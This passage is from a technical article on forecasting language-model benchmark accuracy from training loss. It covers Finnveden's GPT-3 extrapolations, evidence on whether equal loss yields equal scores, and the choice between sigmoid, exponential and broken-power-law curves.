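A few months later, Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models trained on images of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels, and proposed a different explanation. Larger models learn more from each example the first time they see it, so as models grow, they should eventually learn nearly everything they can from the data in a single pass, or epoch. The compute law would then bend to follow the slower law for data. Loss would keep falling, but each improvement would take more compute. Henighan and colleagues called this hypothesis plausible but did not test it. They also showed that changing one exponent by 5% moves the crossing a long way.

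The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the scaling inconsistency*, explained the idea by comparing training to mining a quarry, with the model as the extractor and the text as the quarry. A larger model is a better extractor. While the extractor wastes most of the stone, improving it takes less compute than running it for longer. Once it gets nearly everything out, getting more stone requires a bigger quarry. The rule of stopping 10% short of the final loss also fails at that point, because a single pass over the text already brings the model closer than that. nostalgebraist read the training curves as showing that GPT-3, with about 238 billion distinct training tokens, was already about at that point.

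Finnveden accepted this explanation and projected compute from $C(L)$ with a single pass through the text. A model must train on each token at least once, so $6ND$ is a lower bound on the compute. Past the crossing, this bound is higher than the compute law's estimate, so the compute law must be wrong there. In the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden (2022) confirmed that this was why text grew faster in the forecast than in Kaplan's recipe. Before the crossing, the bound is too low because smaller models need several passes. GPT-3 used about 6 times the compute that the formula gives for its loss, and Finnveden thought the projection was unlikely to be too low by more than that.

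A single pass over the text was a reasonable guess. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* notes that most earlier large language models had trained for one epoch. Finnveden's choice also anticipated part of the Chinchilla result. Along the path that $C(L)$ describes, parameters grow as $C^{0.58}$ and text as $C^{0.42}$, which is much closer to DeepMind's equal split than Kaplan's recipe was. The Chinchilla law has no such contradiction, because the same formula gives both its compute-optimal path and the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text.

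### The 2020 forecasts

Finnveden drew these conclusions from the extrapolated curves, at 2020 prices and with 2020 methods:

| Increase in compute | Cost in dollars | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 100 million | Somewhat surprising if this brought near-optimal scores |
| 1,000 times | about 1 billion | Near-optimal scores are at least about this far away |
| 10,000 times | about 10 billion | Might be enough |
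| 100,000 to 1 million times | 100 billion to 1 trillion | More likely than not enough |

GPT-3's training took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 1.3 million dollars at the same price. The cost formula gives a loss of about 1.2 for a thousand times that compute, and about 1.0 to 0.9 for 100,000 to a million times. If Kaplan and colleagues were right that the loss levels off at or before 1.7, no amount of compute would reach those values.

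The forecasts assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware, but Finnveden expected both. Finnveden estimated that better methods, after allowing for possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of text, would cut the cost in the table's last row by about a factor of ten, to between 10 and 100 billion dollars. Cheaper hardware over the next 5 to 10 years would reduce it to between 1 and 10 billion. Finnveden made these adjustments by judgement, without fitting a trend. Finnveden also wrote that it would be unsurprising if new architectures or training methods made training 10 to 100 times as efficient within five years, a gain as large as the gap between some rows of the table.

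It was also uncertain whether there would be enough text. Training with a thousand times GPT-3's compute calls for about 9 trillion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, but Finnveden estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over 1 trillion tokens. By the cost formula, a developer would use all of it at about 16 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden estimated that Google's scanned books held another 4 trillion words and thought that developers could probably collect ten times as much text as Common Crawl held. If they had to use less useful data such as video, training might cost up to ten times as much.

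Finnveden also expected that a model with near-optimal scores would be able to automate many specific tasks, such as customer service, scheduling and routine coding, for less than a cent per word. It probably would not automate most of the economy, in his post's assessment. The post also used the benchmarks to check a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how many parameters a transformative AI system would need. The report's median estimate was close to the size at which the extrapolated scores approached their maximum. Finnveden took that as some evidence that the median was roughly right, although Cotra's 80% range ran from 300 billion parameters to a billion billion.

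Finnveden called all these conclusions tentative and invited readers to "incinerate" them. In follow-up posts, Finnveden compared the forecasts with the results of later models, starting with Google's PaLM in 2022.

### What the forecast assumes

The method assumes that loss predicts benchmark performance equally well no matter how a model reached that loss, an assumption Finnveden called crucial. It fails if small models trained on a lot of text do systematically better or worse on benchmarks than large models trained on less text to the same loss. Finnveden was happy to assume that they don't, because lower loss seemed to be an excellent predictor of better scores and small deviations on single benchmarks should average out.

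The GPT-3 results can't be used to tell whether ability depends on loss or directly on size, because all eight models trained on the same amount of text and the larger ones always had lower loss. The forecast also applies the curve to models with a quite different ratio of text to parameters. The projected model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute has about 0.6 tokens per parameter, roughly a third of GPT-3's ratio. The forecast is too low if large models score higher at a given loss, and too high if models trained on a lot of text do.

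Two findings indirectly supported this at the time. Henighan and colleagues found that models of different sizes did about equally well on mathematics problems when they had the same training loss, even on problems harder than those in training. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on unfamiliar kinds of text depended almost entirely on its loss on familiar text, and not on how long it had trained. These findings cover narrow, machine-generated problems and text prediction, so they only suggest what would happen on few-shot benchmarks.

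The forecast also assumes that both fitted relationships hold far outside the data. The thousandfold projection requires about 6,000 times the parameters and 250 times the text of the largest runs that Kaplan and colleagues used to fit their law. The curve from loss to accuracy is extrapolated too, because the average score was still well below its ceiling and nobody had seen how the curve would bend at higher scores.

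Kaplan's law has no term for irreducible loss, although every text has some. If the loss flattens out, the points on a plot of scores against log loss bunch together horizontally, even though the model may still be improving. Finnveden expected scores to keep rising with compute roughly as before, and thought the steady relationship was probably between the reducible loss and the gap to the best possible score. A result from image models supports this. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their models to classify pictures, the error rate kept falling smoothly with model size, even above 10 million parameters, where the loss at predicting pixels was already close to the irreducible loss.

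A curve fitted to one set of losses also cannot be applied directly to another. When readers asked in 2022 how the Chinchilla law would change the forecast, Finnveden replied that its losses and Kaplan's were "pretty incomparable". The Chinchilla law has a floor of 1.69 nats, while the 2020 projection continued down through 1.5 to 1.0. To forecast accuracy from a Chinchilla loss, Finnveden would first have had to work out which GPT-3 loss it corresponded to.

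## Do models with the same loss get the same scores?

The 2020 forecast works only if a model's score depends on its loss, $L(N,D)$, and on nothing else. With $a(N,D)$ for the model's accuracy on a benchmark, the assumption is that there is a single function $f$ such that

$$a(N,D) = f\big(L(N,D)\big)$$

A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly should then get the same score if their losses are equal. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, for example, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens would have the same loss as GPT-3, which is about 13 times as large. Under the assumption, the two models would get the same score on every benchmark, apart from noise.

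Models with the same loss need not get the same scores. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and two models can reach the same average in different ways. As a made-up example, suppose half of the text is code and half is fiction. A model with losses of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on fiction has the same average as one with losses of 1.4 and 2.6, but it would probably do better on a programming test.

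Models with equal loss on the same text whose scores differ by more than noise would refute the assumption. A consistent advantage for larger models would make the forecasts least reliable, since the forecasts are about larger models.

Some experiments measured scores with few-shot prompting, and others measured them after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. The forecasts are about prompted models, so only the experiments with prompting test the assumption directly.

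### Checkpoints from one model family

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. An early checkpoint of a large model can have the same loss as a late checkpoint of a small one, so checkpoints make it possible to compare models of different sizes at the same loss, which the finished GPT-3 models did not. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with two solved examples in each prompt.

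When Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for the six model sizes largely overlapped. At equal training compute, however, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones, except for the smallest, and at equal numbers of training tokens the larger models scored higher. These few-shot results are good evidence for the assumption.

Accuracy on single tasks fluctuated much more during training than the average over 74 tasks did. Xia and colleagues also generated text on which models with similar overall loss behaved differently. They chose words to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned high probability and a 30-billion-parameter model assigned low probability. The results were grammatical but odd, such as a story in which the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. Larger models had higher perplexity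 on this text, and perplexity on it followed overall perplexity less closely than perplexity on other generated text did. So models with equal loss are not identical, even if the differences mostly disappear in the average.

### Varying size and training text separately

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained their own models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and architecture. They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language. The prompts for eight datasets contained solved examples, and the prompts for the other four did not.

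Their first experiment followed three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of training. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On each dataset, the checkpoints from all three models fell on the same curve of score against loss. The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

Some of that correlation is automatic, because loss and scores both improve during any successful training run. The correlation also doesn't rule out a small effect of model size. At −0.994, scores typically differ from a straight line by about 11% of their standard deviation, or roughly one point if the standard deviation is ten. The overlap between the three models is therefore better evidence than the correlation that models with the same loss get the same scores.

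Checkpoints also share a weakness with the Kaplan scaling law, because the learning rate is still high partway through a run. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models to completion, each with a learning-rate schedule that matched the length of its run. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, or about 5 to 1,700 tokens per parameter. Their scores also fell largely on one curve per dataset. Among these researchers' experiments, this one comes closest to testing the assumption as the forecasts use it, because the ratio of tokens to parameters varied so widely.

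But on four of the datasets, all 28 models scored close to chance, so their scores couldn't show whether equal loss gives equal scores once a model can do the task. For those four, the only evidence comes from the checkpoints of the three larger models.

Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published charts for LLaMA, Meta's family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most points again followed one trend on six question-answering and commonsense tests. But during the first 10% of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggested that Meta might have smoothed the curves, which would distort the early points most, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

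### The loss threshold

The four datasets on which the 28 models failed were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. On all four, the three larger models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the other eight datasets, scores improved from the start.

The threshold was about the same for exams and word problems in both languages, so the format of the questions is unlikely to explain it. Like MMLU, the reading test RACE uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples, but scores on RACE rose steadily. Du and colleagues suspected that the scores followed different patterns because MMLU is harder. A RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know the subject already.

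Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern on six BIG-bench tasks, where accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). The models were trained on different text with different tokenisers, so the closeness of the two figures may be a coincidence.

Du and colleagues tried two continuous measures on MMLU and C-Eval to test a common objection, that such jumps come from the scoring. A multiple-choice answer is marked right or wrong, so a model could steadily raise the probability of the right option without gaining any points. The first measure, the probability of the correct option, also stayed flat until the threshold. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the subject. On a four-choice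 test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers "A" with certainty scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 therefore count as progress, and the models reached them only after passing the threshold.

Xia and colleagues, by contrast, found from their checkpoints that tasks with sudden jumps between finished models improved smoothly over the course of training. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect options both rose throughout training and separated only late. Du and colleagues took this late separation as support for a threshold, since a model answers a question correctly only when it gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. In both accounts, accuracy alone gives a forecaster little warning that scores are about to rise.

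The threshold led Du and colleagues to redefine an emergent ability. The usual definition, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace to Jason Wei and colleagues, is an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. The new definition replaces size with loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. With $\eta$ for the loss threshold, normalised accuracy is

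$$a_{\text{norm}} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss falls. This definition also implies a minimum model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, Du and colleagues write the loss as $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha_N}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on that many tokens, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are fitted constants. The loss reaches the threshold when

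$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

A model scores above chance only if it is larger than a minimum size. That size depends on the amount of training text, because more text lowers $L_\infty$. The table shows how much the minimum size changes, based on the refitted Chinchilla law and an assumed threshold of 2.2 nats on DeepMind's text. The real threshold on that text is unknown.

| Training tokens | Loss of an infinitely large model | Smallest model that reaches 2.2 nats |
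|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 2.12 | 79 billion parameters |
| 100 billion | 2.01 | 6.4 billion |
| 300 billion | 1.95 | 2.7 billion |
| 3 trillion | 1.87 | 1.3 billion |

With fewer than about 16 billion tokens, no model would be large enough to reach the loss threshold. An ability can therefore seem to require a huge model in one family but appear in a small model in another, even if the threshold is the same for both.

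A threshold makes forecasting difficult when every existing model's loss is above it. The models all score at chance, so their scores don't show at what loss improvement will begin or how fast it will be. Du and colleagues also warned that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

### Unequal scores after further training

Several researchers found models with the same loss but clearly different scores, though they measured the scores after training the models further. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained over 200 models of different sizes and shapes to fill in missing stretches of text, then fine-tuned them. A model's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, hardly affected its pretraining loss but greatly affected its score. In one pair, a 12-layer model had better perplexity than a 32-layer model but a lower SuperGLUE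 score (76.5 compared with 79.9).

Tay and colleagues did not dispute the overall trend. A tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one, whatever its shape. But they argued that developers usually choose between models of similar size, and among those the model with the lower loss can score worse.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), the same team, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, then compared ten architectures. They trained all ten on the same text with the same tokeniser, then fine-tuned them. The standard architecture is the transformer, which can process each token using information from any other token available to the model. The table pairs three sizes of transformer with other architectures that had the same loss. GLUE is an older and easier suite of language tests than SuperGLUE.

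| Architecture | Parameters | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 223 million | 1.75 | 83.8 | 74.0 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.3 billion | 1.75 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| Funnel transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 |
| Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 87.8 | 81.5 |
| Transformer with gated layers | 2.85 billion | 1.49 | 87.6 | 82.9 |

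The convolution model, which combines only nearby tokens in each layer, scored about ten points lower than a transformer a tenth of its size. The funnel transformer, which shortens the input as it passes through the layers, also scored badly. Tay and colleagues pointed out that SuperGLUE tasks often require comparing two separate passages, which convolutions are poorly suited to. The gated model is much closer to a standard transformer and had scores similar to one. So a forecaster has more reason to worry about unusual architectures than about small changes to the usual one.

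In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether model size could affect downstream scores even at equal loss. They generated artificial text from three sources with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they nearly reached it. They trained the models to fill in a hidden word, then scored them using fine-tuning or a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

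At nearly the same loss, larger models scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points higher on the probes for the three kinds of text. Training longer also helped after the loss had stopped falling. Another test used a model deliberately trained to have poor internal representations with almost no increase in loss. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained model, but its accuracy on one task was 42.3% instead of 49.2%. A probe on the true probabilities, which have the lowest possible loss (3.196), reached only 39.7%.

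Liu and colleagues explained this by how training moves a model's parameters. Once the loss is near its minimum, random variation in training pushes the parameters towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Models in flatter regions had more useful internal representations, and larger models could reach flatter regions.

This explanation matters less for few-shot prompting than for probing, because a probe reads a model's internal activations, while a prompted model answers using its output probabilities. Two models that gave exactly the same probabilities to every text would give the same few-shot answers, however different they were inside. Real models are also much further from the lowest possible loss than the deliberately damaged model, which was within 0.01 nats of it. The refitted Chinchilla law puts Chinchilla about 0.16 nats above its irreducible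 loss. Du and colleagues also objected that large language models are far from the conditions in which the effect appeared.

However, Liu and colleagues cite one prompting study, by Sang Michael Xie and others, in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. That study also used artificial text, so the experiments on OPT and on the models of Du and colleagues are a better guide to real benchmarks. Neither set of experiments showed an advantage for larger models.

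### Unequal few-shot scores from different text

The most serious counterexample comes from few-shot prompting itself. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of HyperCLOVA, Naver's Korean model in the style of GPT-3, on different kinds of Korean text, with the same vocabulary and number of training steps. They measured each version's perplexity on the same held-out text, drawn equally from seven sources. The table shows these perplexities converted to loss, along with few-shot scores on three tests. Always giving the most common answer would score about 50% on the film-review test.

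| Training text | Loss, nats | Sentiment of film reviews, accuracy | Reading comprehension, exact matches | News topics, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 4.79 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 5.03 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 5.14 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| Questions and answers | 5.24 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Comments | 5.42 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 36.2 |
| Five public datasets | 5.42 | 69.9 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
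| News | 5.46 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |

The model trained on online communities had the third-lowest loss in the table but could hardly use the examples in its prompts. Two models with higher losses, one trained on comments and the other on the public datasets, beat it on all three tests. These two had almost identical losses, but one scored ten points higher on film reviews and the other got twice as many exact matches in reading comprehension.

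The online-communities model's low few-shot score on news topics seems to come partly from difficulty learning from examples. It scored 38.1 without any examples but only 11.0 with 70. The differences between the models were also much smaller after fine-tuning. So fine-tuning can hide differences that matter for few-shot forecasts, and it can also reveal some that may not matter for them.

The amount of distinct text mattered as well. When Shin and colleagues cut the blog text from 54 to 27 billion tokens and repeated it more often, the loss rose by only 0.06 nats, but exact matches fell from 49.1% to 10.9%. Few-shot scores followed perplexity closely within a single training run on all the sources together, but not across models trained on different text.

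### Why the training text makes the difference

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this pattern directly by changing one part of the training set-up at a time. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, from their own models and from public ones. For each checkpoint they compared the validation loss on general text with the task loss, the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, with no solved examples in the prompt. For each set-up, the two losses followed a curve of the form

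$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

where $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants and the two $E$ terms are the irreducible losses for models trained on that text. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens appears in the formula. If a change to the set-up left the checkpoints on the same curve, then it affected the task loss only through the validation loss.

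Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection, The Pile, shifted it slightly. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in, or the learning rate had almost no effect. Changing the tokeniser had only a minor effect once Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss per byte of text instead of per token. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, also had only a minor effect.

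The table compares pairs of models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains a broader range of web pages, and The Pile contains many kinds of documents.

| Training text | Architecture | Average validation loss | Average task loss | Task loss on MMLU | Task loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
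| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, 3.58, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. Architectures trained on the same text differ by at most 0.16. No collection is best on every task. FineWeb-Edu gives a far lower task loss on MMLU, whose exam questions resemble educational pages, while C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag.

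Du and colleagues varied model size and training length on fixed text, whereas Shin and colleagues varied the text at a fixed model size, so their results don't conflict. Lourie and colleagues gave the name "perplexity-capability correspondence" to the resulting rule that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities. They tested it on their own carefully tuned models by moving the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer in a manageable range. Both designs followed the same trend from loss to accuracy on several easy benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues also stated that the correspondence doesn't hold when the training data changes.

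Similar learning across architectures may be part of the reason. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed over 1,400 checkpoints of models with three architectures and 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models all went through the same phases, first matching the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences. The phases were also the same for two training datasets, so similar word predictions are not enough to guarantee similar benchmark results.

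The evidence that models with the same loss get the same scores has limits. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss, and a model can lower its loss on the right answers without ranking them above the wrong ones. Mamba never beat chance on one of their science tests, although its task loss followed the curve. They also trained their own models on no more than the compute-optimal amount of text, so the best evidence about heavily overtrained models still comes from Du and colleagues.

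Some public models departed from the curve despite training on the same text, possibly because their input and output embeddings shared parameters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite a method that starts with a shallow model and adds layers during training, which changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. They thought other architectures were unlikely to change the relation much. That seems too confident, since they tested only transformers and Mamba, and the convolution models of Tay and colleagues did badly after fine-tuning. Nobody in these studies tested convolution models with few-shot prompts.

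### Forecasts within one data recipe

A developer who keeps the mixture of training text fixed can fit a loss-to-accuracy curve to small models or checkpoints and use it to forecast the accuracy of a larger model, even one with a different ratio of tokens to parameters. The forecast is more reliable for an average over many tasks than for a single task, and it requires some models that already score above chance.

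The GPT-3 models meet the main condition, because all eight trained on the same mixture of text. Keeping the training recipe fixed is harder in longer forecasts. The models in Finnveden's projection are less likely to meet the condition, because they need far more text than GPT-3 had. OpenAI would have had to find new text or repeat the old text many times, and either could change the relationship between loss and scores.

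Equal loss is only weak evidence that models from different laboratories will get equal scores, even when the loss is measured on the same text. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better data filtering. More tokens would move a model along the curve that relates loss to accuracy, but better filtering could shift the curve itself. Post-training can also raise scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K without further pretraining. To predict the scores of another laboratory's next model, a forecaster should therefore fit a new curve to that laboratory's existing base models and refit it whenever the training text changes.

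## What shape is the curve from loss to accuracy?

A forecaster has to choose a family of curves before fitting one to a laboratory's base models. That choice can determine three things the data don't show: the floor where scores start, the ceiling where they stop, and the loss at which improvement begins to slow.

### The candidate curves

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) uses a straight line and a sigmoid. Gadre and colleagues later proposed an exponential for the error rate averaged over many tasks. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a chain of smoothly joined power laws. In the table, $a$ is normalised accuracy, $\text{Err}$ is the raw error rate and $L$ is the loss. The sigmoid is rewritten so that $L_{1/2}$ is the loss at which accuracy reaches 50%.

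| Curve | Formula | Fitted constants | Floor | Ceiling | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in log loss | $a = p - q\ln L$ | 2 | None | None | None |
| Sigmoid | $a = 1/\left(1+(L/L_{1/2})^{s}\right)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | Always at 50% |
| Exponential | $\text{Err} = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L}$ | 3 | Fitted | Depends on the irreducible loss | None |
| Broken power law, one break | Below | 6 | Optional | Fitted | Fitted |

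In the exponential, $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a very bad model. Each fall in loss of $1/\gamma$ nats multiplies the reduction in error below $\epsilon$ by $e$, so accuracy rises at an increasing rate as the loss falls. This rise stops only because the loss cannot go below the irreducible loss $E$, where the error rate is $\epsilon - ke^{-\gamma E}$.

Plotted against compute, the same formula gives an S-curve. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the reducible loss is a power law in compute, $L - E = \lambda C^{-\eta}$, and substituting it gives

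$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma E}\exp\left(-\gamma\lambda C^{-\eta}\right)$$

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-shaped curve. It is steepest when the reducible loss equals $1/\gamma$, where accuracy is 37% of the way from floor to ceiling.

Caballero and colleagues borrowed their formula from astrophysics. With $y$ for the error and $x$ for whatever the developer scales up, it is

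$$y = y_\infty + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}\,S_1 S_2 \cdots S_n}, \qquad S_i = \left[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right]^{c_i f_i}$$

The constant $y_\infty$ is the error that remains at infinite scale, $b$ sets the overall height, and $c_0$ is the initial slope on logarithmic axes, which is zero if the smallest models score at chance. Each of the $n$ breaks contributes one factor $S_i$, with a position $d_i$, a change of slope $c_i$ and a width $f_i$, where a small $f_i$ means a sharp break. Unlike the other three curves, this one can also reverse direction, which happens when larger models temporarily get worse.

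Finnveden's sigmoid turns out to be a special case. Take normalised scores, one break, a start at chance and a perfect score as the limit, and use $1/L$ as the quantity that grows. With $d$ as the loss at the break, the formula becomes

$$1 - a = \left(1+\left(\frac{d}{L}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-cf}$$

Accuracy first rises from chance as the power $1/f$ of $1/L$, and much later the remaining error shrinks as the power $c$ of $L$. The sigmoid sets both powers equal to $s$, so using it means assuming that how fast models rise above chance also determines how fast they approach a perfect score.

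### Why early points do not fix the bend

The next table compares four invented curves. The first two are sigmoids with ceilings of 100% and 60%. The third is a broken power law that approaches 100% slowly, and the fourth is an exponential with a floor of zero. The last column gives the compute needed under the Kaplan law, relative to the compute needed for a loss of 2.0.

| Loss, nats | Sigmoid to 100% | Sigmoid to 60% | Broken power law | Exponential | Compute |
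|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | |
| 2.4 | 11% | 12% | 12% | 11% | |
| 2.0 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 1 |
| 1.8 | 42% | 38% | 38% | 43% | 11 times |
| 1.5 | 68% | 51% | 56% | 82% | 700 times |
| 1.25 | 86% | 57% | 70% | 143% | 47,000 times |
| 1.0 | 96% | 59% | 81% | 247% | 8 million times |

(The formulas are $1/(1+(L/1.7)^6)$, $0.6/(1+(L/1.95)^{6.82})$, $1-(1+(2.19/L)^{7.14})^{-0.3}$ and $22.3\,e^{-2.2L}$.)

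The curves stay within one percentage point of each other between losses of 3.0 and 2.0. A test of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.2 points when accuracy is 18%, so scores from eight models with losses in that range could not show which curve is right. The forecasts still agree to within about five points at eleven times the compute, but they range from 51% to 82% at 700 times the compute.

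The exponential predicts impossible scores only when it is extended below any plausible irreducible loss. The best score it predicts is 54% if the irreducible loss is 1.69 nats, the original Chinchilla estimate, and 41% if it is 1.82 nats, the refitted estimate.

Forecasters of epidemics and oil production have long had the same trouble. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains it by splitting an S-curve into a growth term and a damping term that slows growth near the ceiling. Forecasters can estimate the growth rate from early data, but the damping is still too weak to measure. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* illustrates this with the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the exponential $0.51e^{0.69x}$. The two stay within 0.02 until the logistic curve reaches its midpoint at $x=0$. At $x=2$, the logistic curve is at 0.88 and the exponential is at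 2.03.

Better measurements would eventually separate those two curves, but they can't always separate S-curves. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family in which every curve is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the lower half would not be enough to determine the ceiling. The researchers also find that fits to early data are biased towards placing the bend close to the latest observation and the ceiling at about twice the current level.

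Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which rules out the fourth curve at losses below about 1.4. This limit doesn't distinguish the first curve from the third, because they have the same ceiling. It also doesn't rule out the second curve if 40% of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answers in the key.

### The dispute over sigmoids

In a 2023 online discussion, Caballero told Finnveden that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately, and recommended the broken power law instead. Finnveden worried that the benchmark scores were "much too noisy" to extend a line from the last few points. As a possible practical compromise, Finnveden suggested treating the upper half of the S-curve as its own power law and fitting it only to scores above about 50%. If broken power laws did better, the speed at which models first improve on chance would be a poor predictor of how fast they approach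 the maximum score, which Finnveden found plausible. Caballero replied by pointing to the fitting instructions in the paper.

Caballero's evidence comes from a public collection of scaling results. Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken power law, three simpler power laws and a flexible S-curve to the smaller runs, then tested how well each predicted the larger ones. The broken power law extrapolated best on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image classification tasks. The S-curve, which comes from Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and includes Finnveden's sigmoid as a special case, was best on none of the language tasks and 14% of the image tasks.

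This counts against sigmoids, though it doesn't resolve the problem of noise. The image tests plotted error against the amount of training data, with each series from a single architecture, whereas Finnveden had eight models and category averages over a handful of benchmarks each. A broken power law with one break has six constants to fit to those eight points. Caballero and colleagues point out that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past scores is weak evidence for the formula. And if a break lies beyond the largest model, its position, width and change of slope barely affect the points the forecaster has.

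*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects to both kinds of curve because a single best fit hides how uncertain the extrapolation is. That seems the better lesson for benchmark forecasts, where several curves fit equally well. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden conceded that the case for sigmoids had never been strong.

### Tasks that stay flat and then jump

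Most of the eleven GPT-3 categories improved at similar rates, but three did not. Scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose very fast. Finnveden suggested that this is because the tasks are narrow, so a model can do them reliably once it has learned how. On ANLI, the adversarial reasoning test, even the largest model scored barely above chance. Extrapolating from the small models alone would have given flat scores on all three tasks, which would have been badly wrong for arithmetic and unscrambling.

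Part of the jump in arithmetic accuracy comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance that each digit is right | Loss per digit, nats | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
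| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 80% adds about 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds about 80. The score can therefore seem to jump even when per-digit accuracy improves steadily.

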